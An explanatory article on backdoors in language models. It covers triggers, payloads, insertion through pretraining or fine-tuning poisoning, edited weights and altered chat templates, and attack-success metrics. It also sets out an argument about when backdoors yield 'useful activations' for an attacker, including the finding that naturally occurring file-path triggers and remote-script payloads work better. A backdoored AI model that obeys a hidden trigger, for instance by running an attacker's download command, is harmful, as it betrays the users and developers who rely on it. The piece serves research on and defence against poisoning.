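# Trigger conditions in backdoored language models: when a hidden behaviour can cause harm

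## What a backdoor, a trigger and a payload are

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. On nearly every input, the model works as its owner expects. When the trigger is present, the model produces the payload, which whoever installed the backdoor chose in advance. A trigger may be an odd string of characters, an ordinary phrase, a topic, a date or the identity of the speaker. A payload may be a wrong answer, a slanted review, a set of dangerous instructions or, if the model can run commands on a computer, an action.

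Research on backdoors began before today's chatbots. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a street-sign classifier that read signs correctly but reported a stop sign as a speed limit when it had a special sticker on it. The paper uses the term "backdoor trigger" for the attacker's secret property of the input, in this case the sticker. Later that year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that about 50 poisoned training samples could make an attack on a face recognition system succeed more than 90% of the time. Later papers put triggers in text. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) used an innocuous sentence inserted into a film review, and *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) used rare letter pairs such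 as "cf".

Chen and colleagues explained the term by analogy with software security, where a backdoor is malicious code that lets in anyone who types a secret password. The analogy is limited because people rarely type a secret password by accident, whereas a language model reads whatever text it is given, and some of that text may contain the trigger even if the attacker didn't put it there.

### A worked example

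Khilar (2026) gives a small, clear example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, which is about reading triggers from a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Khilar fine-tuned small open language models (trained them further on a narrow task) using 171 questions about capital cities. Some phrasings of each question include a suggestion from the user. For example, the user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it might be Quito. In the clean training data, the right answer is Lima whatever the user suggests.

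In the poisoned 12.5% of training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the target answer agrees with the user's suggestion, right or wrong. After training, the model answers "Lima" to the question without the phrase and "Quito" to the same question with it. The payload here is a rule, "agree with the user", and the user supplies the wrong answer. Someone testing the model in the ordinary way would see it answer geography questions competently, and would have to guess the phrase to see anything else.

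Why does training produce this split, instead of a model that is slightly too agreeable all the time? A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the target answers become more probable. Nothing in the procedure demands a single rule for all inputs. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, write the attacker's objective as a sum to minimise:

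L_clean + λ · L_backdoor

L_clean measures the model's error on ordinary examples, L_backdoor measures its error on triggered examples (where "correct" means the attacker's chosen output), and λ sets how heavily the triggered examples count. The two terms conflict only where the model cannot distinguish triggered inputs from ordinary ones. Because only triggered inputs contain the phrase, training can lower both errors by making the model's answer depend on whether the phrase is present.

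Gu and colleagues describe a backdoored network as if it were two networks, one that does the intended task and one that only detects the trigger, with a final layer that lets the detector override the first network's output. An attacker usually cannot add a second network to someone else's design, so the poisoned training has to build the detector into the weights of the existing network.

The training examples determine what the model learns to recognise as the trigger. Khilar also trained the models on decoy phrases, which shared some of the trigger's wording but were paired with honest answers. A model that agreed with the user after any unfamiliar prefix would have got those examples wrong.

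### How a backdoor gets in

The routes differ mainly in what the attacker has to control.

The most remote place to plant a backdoor is pretraining data, the huge body of mostly public web text from which a model first learns language. An attacker publishes documents and waits for a developer to collect them. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch with 0.1% of the text poisoned. The backdoor survived later training on clean data that turned the models into agents that issue shell commands. The amount of poison may not need to grow with the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Davies and Gal (2025) report that as few as 250 documents could backdoor models of both 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model trained on over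 20 times more data.

In the Peru example, the backdoor enters through fine-tuning data. These datasets are much smaller and developers usually watch them more closely, but an attacker may still be able to tamper with them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, points out that developers may gather instructions and feedback from large numbers of people.

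An attacker who has a model's weights can edit them directly to link the trigger to the payload. Mahmoud and colleagues include such backdoors in their tests. The attacker then needs somebody to use the edited model. Kurita and colleagues imagine an attacker who runs a copy of a popular download site, or who offers weights supposedly specialised for some field. They showed that a backdoor in such weights can persist after the victim fine-tunes them on clean data.

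The last route leaves the model's weights unchanged. Open models come with a chat template, a small program that runs every time somebody uses the model and turns the conversation into the format the model expects. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) altered the template so that it adds a hidden instruction to the prompt whenever a trigger phrase appears. The package is then backdoored, but the model is not poisoned, because a poisoned model is one whose training data or weights somebody tampered with. This distinction makes no practical difference to a person who uses the package as downloaded, but replacing the template with a clean one removes the backdoor.

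### Measuring a backdoor

Most backdoors can be described with two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model handles correctly. Khilar measured each on 96 test prompts. A working backdoor had an ASR near 1.00, and clean accuracy stayed at about 0.88.

An attacker needs good results on both measures. Gu and colleagues make the second a formal condition. The user tests the model on held-out examples that the attacker cannot see, and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a set threshold. The user would therefore reject a model before deployment if the backdoor badly reduced its ordinary performance.

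Attack success rates need careful reading, partly because a clean model sometimes gives the attacker's intended answer by mistake. Kurita and colleagues measured how often a trigger word led a sentiment classifier to label a negative review positive. They counted only negative reviews, because a positive review labelled positive is not evidence of a backdoor. An untampered model mislabelled 4.2% of the negative reviews. When the attacker knew the victim's fine-tuning data, the poisoned models mislabelled 100%, and the difference is the effect of the backdoor. The poisoned models' clean accuracies were between 91.5% and 93.1%, compared with 92.9% for the untampered model.

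More importantly for judging danger, an attack success rate is measured only on inputs that already contain the trigger. It doesn't measure how often such inputs occur in real use, or whether the payload achieves anything once it appears. A backdoor with a 100% success rate does nothing if nobody ever types its trigger.

Language models add a complication that classifiers mostly lack, because the same prompt can yield a different output each time. Researchers therefore also report Pass@k, the share of prompts on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary single-attempt rate. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

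Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A backdoor that rarely works on a single attempt can still be likely to work if the attacker can try many times. If each of 32 attempts independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^32, or about 19%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 81% of the time.

The right figure depends on the attack. Hu and colleagues report Pass@32 as their main result, arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. That seems fair when the payload takes over a machine and the attacker doesn't care which one. But Pass@32 is a poor measure when the attacker gets only one chance at one victim.

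The formula also assumes that every prompt is equally susceptible, which is rarely true. Suppose the payload always appears on 5% of prompts and never on the others. Pass@1 and Pass@32 are then both 5%, because more attempts never produce the payload on the remaining prompts. Most models presumably fall between equal susceptibility and this all-or-nothing case. Putting an average single-attempt rate into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on Pass@k, and only direct measurement gives the true value.

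### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and cruder poisoning

Backdoors are easy to confuse with three other kinds of attack, partly because all of them can end in the same bad output.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round the restrictions on what a model will produce, for instance by drawing it into a role-play. It exploits a weakness in the model as its developer left it, whereas a backdoor is a weakness that somebody put there deliberately. Gu and colleagues made the same distinction for image classifiers, describing adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause an error) as bugs in non-malicious models. The outward effects can be identical, though, so a single exchange may not reveal which kind of attack it was. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, describe backdoors whose trigger works as a universal jailbreak, so that one word or phrase unlocks harmful answers to any request.

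Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. The attack works because language models draw no firm boundary between instructions they should follow and data they should only process. Here too, nobody has tampered with the model. The injected text has to state what the attacker wants, while a backdoor trigger can be gibberish because the model has already been trained to respond to it.

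A backdoor and prompt injection can work together. Hu and colleagues tested a trigger made of rare characters by placing it inside ticket excerpts, chat messages and log fragments attached to a harmless request, which is how an injected instruction would arrive. The altered chat templates of Fogel and colleagues are a borderline case. The template inserts an instruction into the prompt and an unmodified model obeys it, which resembles prompt injection. But the template comes with the model and stays dormant until the trigger appears, and that dormancy is a good reason to call it a backdoor.

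A cruder form of poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning, has no trigger. An attacker corrupts the training data so that the model performs worse in general. They note that standard performance measures usually expose this because the damage is widespread. Those measures miss a backdoor because it causes damage only on inputs that the tester is unlikely to try.

### An instruction to answer in Spanish

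These distinctions leave it unclear whether an ordinary instruction can be a trigger. In a post on defending models against data poisoning, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that a model will answer in Spanish if somebody types "Respond Spanish:" in front of a text. Training has taught the model to change its behaviour when a short prefix appears and to behave as usual otherwise. On whether the prefix is a trigger, they write, "Mechanistically, it sort of is!", but they set the case aside because it is not malicious.

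Studying the mechanism more closely is unlikely to show what separates "Quartz ledger:" from "Respond Spanish:". Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the training data, unless one makes some further assumption about the attack. The difference has to do with the people around the model, and the three obvious candidates are harm, intent and concealment.

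Harm is a poor criterion for defining a backdoor. One of Mahmoud and colleagues' test models responds to its trigger by printing a menacing slogan instead of answering a question about careers. This hurts nobody, but it is plainly a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues use malicious intent as their test, which is right for deciding which backdoors are worth defending against. As a definition it is too narrow, because it excludes the backdoors that Khilar planted in order to study them.

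Concealment better distinguishes a backdoor from an ordinary feature. A user who types "Respond Spanish:" can tell from the words what the model will do, and the developer would gladly document the feature. "Quartz ledger:" gives no hint of its effect, and an owner who discovered it would want it removed. But concealment alone is too broad a criterion, because models probably learn many odd conditional habits from their data that nobody planted or has noticed, and calling each of these a backdoor would stretch the word. A backdoor must also be intentional, though not necessarily malicious. Someone must have chosen the condition and the output, and hidden them from the people who rely on the model.

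If that is right, harm is not part of the definition of a backdoor. A model can have a backdoor for as long as it is in use and harm nobody, either because the trigger never appears or because the payload has no effect when the trigger does appear.

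## The argument that a backdoor must activate usefully to cause harm

If a model can carry a backdoor for its whole working life and harm nobody, then installing a backdoor is only the start of an attack. To get anything out of it, the attacker needs five things to be true:

1. The backdoor is present in the model that people use.
2. The trigger occurs in something that this model reads.
3. The model then produces the payload.
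4. The payload takes effect, for instance because a command actually runs.
5. The effect serves the attacker's purpose.

An activation is useful if all of these conditions hold. Without a useful activation, the attacker gains almost nothing from the backdoor, but other people can still be harmed.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives the closest published version of the argument. It concerns an agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) that leaks a secret, and it takes the form of a conjunction:

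S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

The symbol ∧ means "and". S is the agent's access to a secret, T is the activation of the trigger, A is the authority to act, E is a permitted route out of the system, and R is an adversary who can receive and decode the result. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak. For example, a model on a machine with no network connection cannot send anything out, even if it has a backdoor.

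### How an attack can fail at each step

An attacker who wants to poison pretraining data first has to get the poisoned text collected, which may not be very hard. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that poison in public web comments could affect more documents than the Wikipedia portion of Dolma 3, an open training corpus, contains.

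For a backdoor to cause harm, somebody must also choose to use the model that contains it. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and found that simple fine-tuning methods often damaged them. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give truthful answers, their accuracy ranged from about 7.5 points below to 10 points above that of a model fine-tuned on clean data. The poisoned models were also easier to jailbreak by ordinary means. The researchers doubt that anyone would put such a model into production, and if nobody does, no defence against its backdoor is needed.

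A backdoor can cause harm only if its trigger appears, either because the attacker plants it or because the victim's own inputs contain it. The only exception is a hidden behaviour that needs no trigger, such as the secret loyalty described in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, where the model pursues a hidden goal all the time.

Experiments often stop at the model's output, so it is easy to confuse producing a payload with the payload taking effect. Hu and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the output contained the attacker's shell command. They then asked another language model to check a sample of these outputs, and it judged that 98.5% of the commands produced in response to one kind of trigger, and 93.7% for the other, would run if somebody pasted them into a shell. The commands were therefore almost always well formed, but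 fewer might run on a real machine, because an agent may work in a sandbox (an isolated environment) or need a person's approval for risky commands. Hu and colleagues recommend such defences partly because they work whatever the trigger is.

The surrounding software can matter as much as the model. Matsuoka observes that the same hidden behaviour might only produce suspicious text in a chat window, fail harmlessly in a read-only sandbox, or become destructive in an agent with shell access and cloud credentials.

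Finally, a payload can take effect and still be worthless to the attacker. The stolen file may be a copy of a public document, or the command may run on a test machine that its owner wipes an hour later. The benefit may also go to another person. Matsuoka points out that someone who had no part in creating a backdoor may discover its trigger and use it.

Complete attacks may be rare because they can fail in many ways. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly documented case in which a dormant implant led to destructive action across many agents. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a successful one might go unnoticed or unreported.

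### Counting useful activations

A simple formula turns the argument into a count:

expected useful activations = interactions × prevalence × success rate × share of payloads that take effect

An interaction is one occasion on which the model reads an input and responds. Prevalence is the share of inputs that contain the trigger, and the success rate is the ASR on those that do. The formula assumes that the backdoor is present. If there is a one in ten chance that the poison reached the deployed model, the expected total falls to a tenth. The formula also assumes that the attacker wants every effect that occurs. If the attacker wants only some of them, the formula needs another factor for that share.

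The following figures are invented to illustrate the calculation. They compare two backdoors across a million interactions, one with a planted trigger and one with a naturally occurring trigger.

| | Planted trigger | Naturally occurring trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions containing the trigger | 20 | 2,000 |
| Success rate | 90% | 60% |
| Payloads produced | 18 | 1,200 |
| Share of payloads that take effect | 50% | 5% |
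| Expected useful activations | 9 | 60 |

The planted trigger leads to a useful activation 45% of the time it appears, against 3% for the naturally occurring one. But the naturally occurring trigger appears a hundred times as often, so it produces more useful activations overall. It would have to appear in fewer than 300 interactions for the planted trigger to produce more. Someone who compared only the success rates, 90% for the planted trigger and 60% for the naturally occurring one, would wrongly conclude that the planted backdoor was more productive.

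The naturally occurring trigger also produces 1,140 payloads that achieve nothing for the attacker, compared with 9 for the planted trigger. Each of these payloads is a strange output that somebody might notice and report, and the formula leaves out that risk.

Matsuoka declines to multiply terms like these into an estimate, because the available studies use incompatible scales and environments. That is a fair concern about the source of the numbers, but the multiplication is valid if every share comes from the same deployment and each one covers only the cases that passed the previous step. It becomes unreliable when someone combines a success rate from one laboratory's test prompts with a guess about another company's sandboxes. For now, the formula is more useful for finding which term limits an attack than for predicting a total.

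### The 250-document experiment

The 250-document result that Davies and Gal reported in October 2025 shows how different installing a backdoor can be from using one. Alexandra Souly of the UK AI Security Institute was the first author of the study. Earlier work on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Even 0.1% of a large model's training data is an impractical amount of text, so the assumption implied that larger models were harder to poison. Souly's team asked whether the absolute number of poisoned documents mattered instead.

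They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

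A successfully poisoned model would write random gibberish after the trigger phrase and continue normally without it. The team measured this with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. They compared each model's output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a noticeable breakdown.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, and by the end of training the increase in perplexity exceeded 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035%, over 20 times as much, for the smallest model, yet the outcome was similar. The backdoor also tended to appear after a model had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text it had processed by then.

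The team chose gibberish largely because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers is harder to study at that stage, because a model without safety training will readily continue a harmful text. They also tested other payloads. In one experiment they resumed pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German. In another they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. This held in the harmful-request experiment even as the fine-tuning set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

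These experiments support part of the attack argument by showing that a model can learn to connect a trigger with a crude payload from very little poison. Like any test on triggered prompts, they don't measure prevalence. They also don't establish whether the backdoor would remain in a finished product. When the team trained the German-switching models to answer in English even if the user wrote in German, as a stand-in for safety training, the attack success rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter model fell almost to zero. Davies and Gal and their co-authors say that they did not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack, since they did not test any of their attacks after realistic post-training (the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant).

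Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the behaviours tested as "low-stakes" and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful payloads. It notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to make models write vulnerable code or bypass their safety training than to make them produce gibberish. Anthropic also argues that the main obstacle for attackers has always been getting any chosen document into the training data, rather than the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

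A year later, Hu and colleagues tried a payload that a criminal might want: a command that gives the attacker control of the user's machine. They tested 250 poisoned documents in five combinations of model size and trigger, and none of the finished agents produced the command. With 2,500 documents, the highest Pass@32 was 1.4%. With 50,000 documents and the rare-character trigger, Pass@32 was 20.8% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters but only 0.8% for one with 4 billion. These were single training runs, so the differences may be mostly noise.

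The harmful payload may not fully explain the gap between the two studies' results, because Hu and colleagues also put their models through full post-training and used a different kind of poisoned document. Either could explain much of the difference. But a real attacker's backdoor would usually have to survive post-training too, so the later result is the better guide to how hard a complete attack is, at least for models of this size.

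The choice of trigger may partly explain why so few poisoned documents were needed in the original study. A reader's comment on *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* contrasts the rare phrase used in that 250-document experiment with poison meant to shift a model's behaviour broadly, where success depended on the poison's share of the data. The suggested reason is that clean documents almost never contain a rare phrase, so they do nothing to train the model out of its response. If this conjecture is right, the backdoors that need the least poison will tend to have the lowest prevalence, and an attacker may need more poison to install a common trigger.

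### Four objections

Accidental activation can harm people without helping the attacker. For example, a poisoned coding assistant that deletes files whenever it reads a certain phrase might delete a student's files because the phrase happens to appear in their notes. Sometimes a backdoor activates without its exact trigger phrase. Hughes and colleagues attached thousands of candidate words to harmful requests and found many besides the planted trigger that made their poisoned models comply.

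This objection refutes the general claim about harm. The student loses the files even if the deletion was an accident and not part of the attack. The claim about the attacker still holds, because the attacker gains nothing from the deletion and may lose the backdoor if the student reports it.

The gibberish payload is a different problem for the argument, because a payload can be simple and still be useful to an attacker. In Anthropic's example, someone puts a trigger on particular websites so that models become unusable when they retrieve pages from them. This attack requires no access to files or permission to run commands, and it succeeds as soon as random text replaces the answer. Post-training might not remove such a backdoor, because Davies and Gal cite earlier work suggesting that gibberish backdoors can survive it in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

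The potential for disruption is a good reason not to dismiss the 250-document result as a laboratory curiosity. It is consistent with the argument, because disruption can serve an attacker's purpose. The attacker still needs a model to read the trigger, however, and a model that suddenly produces nonsense is easy to notice. An attentive operator would probably find the pages responsible and block them.

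An attacker may also need only one success, as Hu and colleagues argue in defence of counting 32 attempts. In the illustrative example, each appearance of the planted trigger has a 45% chance of activating the backdoor usefully. If the appearances are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.55^5, or about 95%. With all twenty appearances, success is practically certain. An attacker who wants to break into one company would therefore care very little whether the expected number of useful activations was nine or sixty.

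A small expected number of successes can still mean a serious danger, but the attacker needs at least one, and as with Pass@k, extra attempts help less when they are not independent. If "half taking effect" means that half of all companies keep their agents in a sandbox, the attacker's chance against a randomly chosen company never rises above 50%, however often the trigger appears. The location of the successes also matters, because sixty useful activations spread over strangers' computers may include none at the company the attacker wanted.

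The last objection is that a backdoor can be expensive even if it never activates. Graf and colleagues note that a developer who learns that somebody has poisoned the pretraining data may have to retrain the model from scratch. Testing does not easily rule out a suspected backdoor either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) emphasises that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, so a long record of good behaviour is only weak reassurance, and a cautious owner might withdraw the model.

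Suspicion of a backdoor is enough to create work for investigators, whether or not one exists. Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen model tried to upload something to a server in Beijing. Many people wondered whether the model had a backdoor, and Check Point replayed the moment 64 times to find out what had happened.

These losses are real and require no activation. They don't help most attackers, because discovery ends the operation. A saboteur who wants a rival's model withdrawn is an exception, since even an inert backdoor can achieve that once the rival finds it. But the harm then comes from the discovery, and a convincing false rumour might have the same effect. The saboteur could make the accusation more convincing by demonstrating the trigger in public, but that would be a useful activation.

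### Harm to others and value to the attacker

It helps to write down the two quantities separately:

value to the attacker = useful activations × average gain from each − cost of the attack

harm to others = damage from all activations, useful or not + cost of suspicion and repair

An attacker whose backdoor never activates usefully has wasted money and effort, except in the unusual case of a saboteur. A dormant backdoor may still have value because the attacker might use it later. That value depends on the chance of useful activations in the future, and it disappears if the trigger can never reach the model or the payload can never take effect.

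A backdoor can cause serious harm to others without ever activating usefully for the attacker, as it does to the student who loses files or the developer who has to retrain a model. Even a useful activation may harm the victim far more than it benefits the attacker.

A safeguard can stop an attacker from gaining much from a backdoor and still leave the company using the model with losses. Suppose the company requires a person to approve every command that its agent proposes, and the staff reliably reject the strange ones. The attacker's expected gain falls close to zero, but the staff still spend time checking the bad commands, and the company still has to replace the model if they discover the backdoor. Showing that nobody could profit from a backdoor is therefore a reason to think that few people would plant one, but a much weaker reason to keep using a model that already has one.

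## Who supplies the trigger: the attacker or the victim's own inputs

One way to classify triggers is to ask what the attacker must still be able to do once the model is in use.

An attacker who uses a planted trigger must still get it into text that the model will read, for example by typing it into a public chatbot, emailing an assistant that sorts somebody's inbox, or editing a web page that an agent is likely to visit. If the trigger occurs naturally, the attacker has nothing left to do, because it appears in the victim's own requests, files or surroundings during ordinary work.

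The distinction is older than language model agents. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier, trained jointly by many people's devices, with a backdoor that makes it label certain cars as birds. The attacker could choose a trigger feature that occurs naturally, such as purple paint, or one that never appears without the attacker's involvement, such as a hat that nobody else owns.

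Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, expressed the same idea with sets. Let X be the set of ordinary inputs and X* the set of inputs that activate the backdoor. The two sets have no members in common if the attacker has to alter an input to activate the backdoor, but they overlap if the trigger occurs naturally. In one of their examples, a classifier rates every review containing a certain name as positive, and the reviewers supply the name themselves.

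Whether a trigger is planted or naturally occurring depends on who supplies it, although planted triggers are often strange and naturally occurring ones usually look innocent. A common phrase is a planted trigger when an attacker types it into a chatbot and a naturally occurring one when a customer types it. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) sorts earlier attacks into those with explicit, attacker-planted triggers and those with benign triggers that depend on meaning, which conflates who supplies the trigger with how it looks. Triggers can be events as well as strings, dates or speakers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that activates when somebody fine-tunes the model, so the victim's own engineers supply the trigger in their normal work.

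### Control and reach

An attacker who supplies the trigger controls when the backdoor activates. They can leave it dormant for a year, use it once against one company and then stop. But they must be able to get the trigger into the model's input, and some deployments offer almost no way to do this. If an agent reads only a company's internal files, the attacker can't trigger the backdoor unless they can get a document into those files.

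An attacker who can alter a model's input may not need a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made this point about image classifiers, calling pixel-pattern backdoors "strictly weaker" than adversarial examples. Such a backdoor requires the attacker to poison the model during training and then alter the image, while an adversarial example fools an untampered model with the altered image alone. The equivalent for a language model is prompt injection, where an attacker who can put text in front of an agent could write the instruction they want it to follow.

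The objection is weaker for language models, because an agent may ignore an injected instruction and a filter may catch it, whereas a trigger can be gibberish. When Hu and colleagues tested their triggers on models trained without poison, the models never produced the attacker's command, so the triggers' effect depended on the poisoning. Still, poisoning a model to respond to a planted trigger is worthwhile only if the trigger works where a plain injected instruction would fail.

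With a naturally occurring trigger, the attacker doesn't need a way to send inputs to the model, and the backdoor can affect people the attacker has never heard of. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Every car running the backdoored model would make this mistake whenever it passed the advertisement, whereas without the backdoor the attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards. However, the attacker can't choose which cars are affected or prevent the mistake from first occurring in front of a test engineer.

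There is also a limit on how common a naturally occurring trigger can be. As Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out, the triggered inputs must be a small part of all inputs, because the model cannot give both the correct answer and the attacker's answer to the same question. Suppose that a model would normally have accuracy A, that the trigger occurs in a share q of the owner's test questions, and that the payload is a wrong answer with attack success rate a. If the model otherwise behaves normally, the owner will measure an accuracy of

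A × (1 − a·q)

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly when its backdoor is inactive, and the trigger activates the backdoor 95% of the time, producing a wrong answer. If the trigger occurs in 1% of the test questions, the measured accuracy falls to 89.1%, a drop the owner could mistake for noise. If it occurs in 20% of them, the accuracy falls to 72.9%, and the owner would probably reject the model.

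This limit holds only if the payload conflicts with the task. An agent that answers a question correctly and also leaks the user's details would lose no marks on a test that grades only answers. Its trigger could therefore be much more common before ordinary accuracy tests revealed the backdoor.

### File paths compared with rare characters

Hu and colleagues tried both kinds of trigger in their pretraining experiment, poisoning 0.1% of the text. Their models used the Qwen3 design, had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, and were trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. The clean post-training consisted of worked examples of instructions and shell commands, training on preferences between safe and unsafe answers, and reinforcement learning on shell tasks that a program could grade. In this scenario, the attacker has no access to the post-training or the machine that runs the agent.

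The planted trigger was a string of rare characters that ordinary text does not contain. The naturally occurring trigger was any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic, since such paths could easily turn up on the company's machines. The researchers made up all the paths. Both triggers had the same payload, a command that downloads a script from a fixed address and runs it.

For each combination of model size and trigger, the researchers trained three models with different random seeds and sampled 32 answers to each of about 1,000 prompts. The table gives the average success rates after all post-training, with the lowest and highest of the three runs in brackets.

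| Parameters | File path, Pass@32 | File path, Pass@1 | Rare characters, Pass@32 | Rare characters, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

In the largest models, the file paths' Pass@32 was about nine times that of the rare characters. On a single attempt, the ratio was about 28. The Pass@32 ratio was smaller because the paths' score was already close to its maximum.

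With the rare characters, the model produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5% of prompts. If each attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, that share would be about 44%. The successes therefore came from a small group of susceptible prompts, on which the average success rate was about 17%.

Average success rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. If the trend continued, the much larger models that companies sell would be even more vulnerable, but three runs per size are weak evidence for that. Among the 1.7-billion-parameter models, Pass@32 for the file paths ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% depending only on the random seed.

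Clean post-training did little to remove the backdoor from the largest models. With the file-path trigger, Pass@32 averaged 30.2% straight after pretraining, 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% at the end. It rose because the models learned the conversation format of the test prompts only during post-training, and they could then use the association they had learned from the poisoned data.

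However, a naturally occurring trigger did not guarantee success, and the style of the poison documents mattered at least as much as the choice of trigger. Hu and colleagues tried two styles, and the table shows results for the more effective one. With the other, the largest models' Pass@32 was 3.2% for the file paths and 0.0% for the rare characters.

The test prompts used 982 file paths that appeared in no poison document. Substituting paths from the poison documents barely changed the results. After the first stage of post-training, Pass@32 for the largest models was 92.0% on the new paths and 92.2% on the familiar ones. The models had learned to treat any path containing the company's name as the trigger, rather than memorizing specific paths. An attacker relying on the victim's own files needs this generalization because they can't know exactly what the victim's folders look like.

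The poisoned models almost never produced the payload without a trigger. After post-training, they did not produce it once on a standard set of 300 shell requests. On the rare-character prompts with the trigger removed, it appeared in at most 0.06% of samples.

### What the comparison leaves open

The two triggers were tested on different kinds of request. Hu and colleagues put the rare characters into requests about files, logs, running processes and disks. They excluded any request to download, install or set something up, because such a request might itself act as a trigger. The file paths appeared in realistic requests to set up software or machines, and the example printed in the paper is a request to use a remote setup script. A command that downloads and runs a script fits that request far better than it fits a question about log files, so some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% almost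 certainly comes from the task rather than the trigger.

The poisoned models may not even have needed the company's name. The models trained without poison never gave the attacker's command, so setup requests alone don't produce it. But the trigger-free tests of the poisoned models did not include setup requests that mention another company's folder. If the models gave the command in response to those too, the real trigger would be wider than the intended one, and the near-zero rate on other prompts would not reveal it. A fairer experiment would put the rare characters into setup requests and the file paths into requests about logs, and add a different company's name as a control.

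The mismatch between the two sets of prompts might not matter to an attacker, who chooses the circumstances in which a naturally occurring trigger appears by choosing the trigger. Paths to configuration files tend to appear when somebody is configuring something, which suits this payload, whereas a planted string arrives during whatever task the agent is doing. The mismatch may therefore reflect a real advantage of naturally occurring triggers, although it provides little evidence about whether models learn ordinary strings more easily than rare ones.

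The experiment also does not measure how common such paths are in real requests, since every file-path prompt contained one. Nobody outside the company is likely to know how many requests there mention one. The trigger could appear outside the company too. Software often installs itself in a folder named after its publisher, so many customers' machines could have similar paths.

### A payload that the attacker can change later

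An attacker who relies on a naturally occurring trigger doesn't know when or on what machine the backdoor will activate. Someone poisoning pretraining data must also choose the payload long before anyone deploys the model. A fixed payload, such as one that copies a particular type of file, would be useless on most of the machines it reached.

The payload in Hu and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem. The model learns one fixed command, which fetches a script from an address the attacker controls. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time without changing the model, and so can wait to decide what it should do until there is a machine to run it on.

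A script that the attacker can adapt raises both the share of activations that serve the attacker's purpose and the average gain from each. If a fixed payload would be useful to the attacker on 2 of every 100 machines it reached, an adaptable script might be useful on most of them, with no improvement in the attack success rate. The attacker also regains some of the control over timing that a naturally occurring trigger gives up, because the script can do nothing significant until the attacker chooses.

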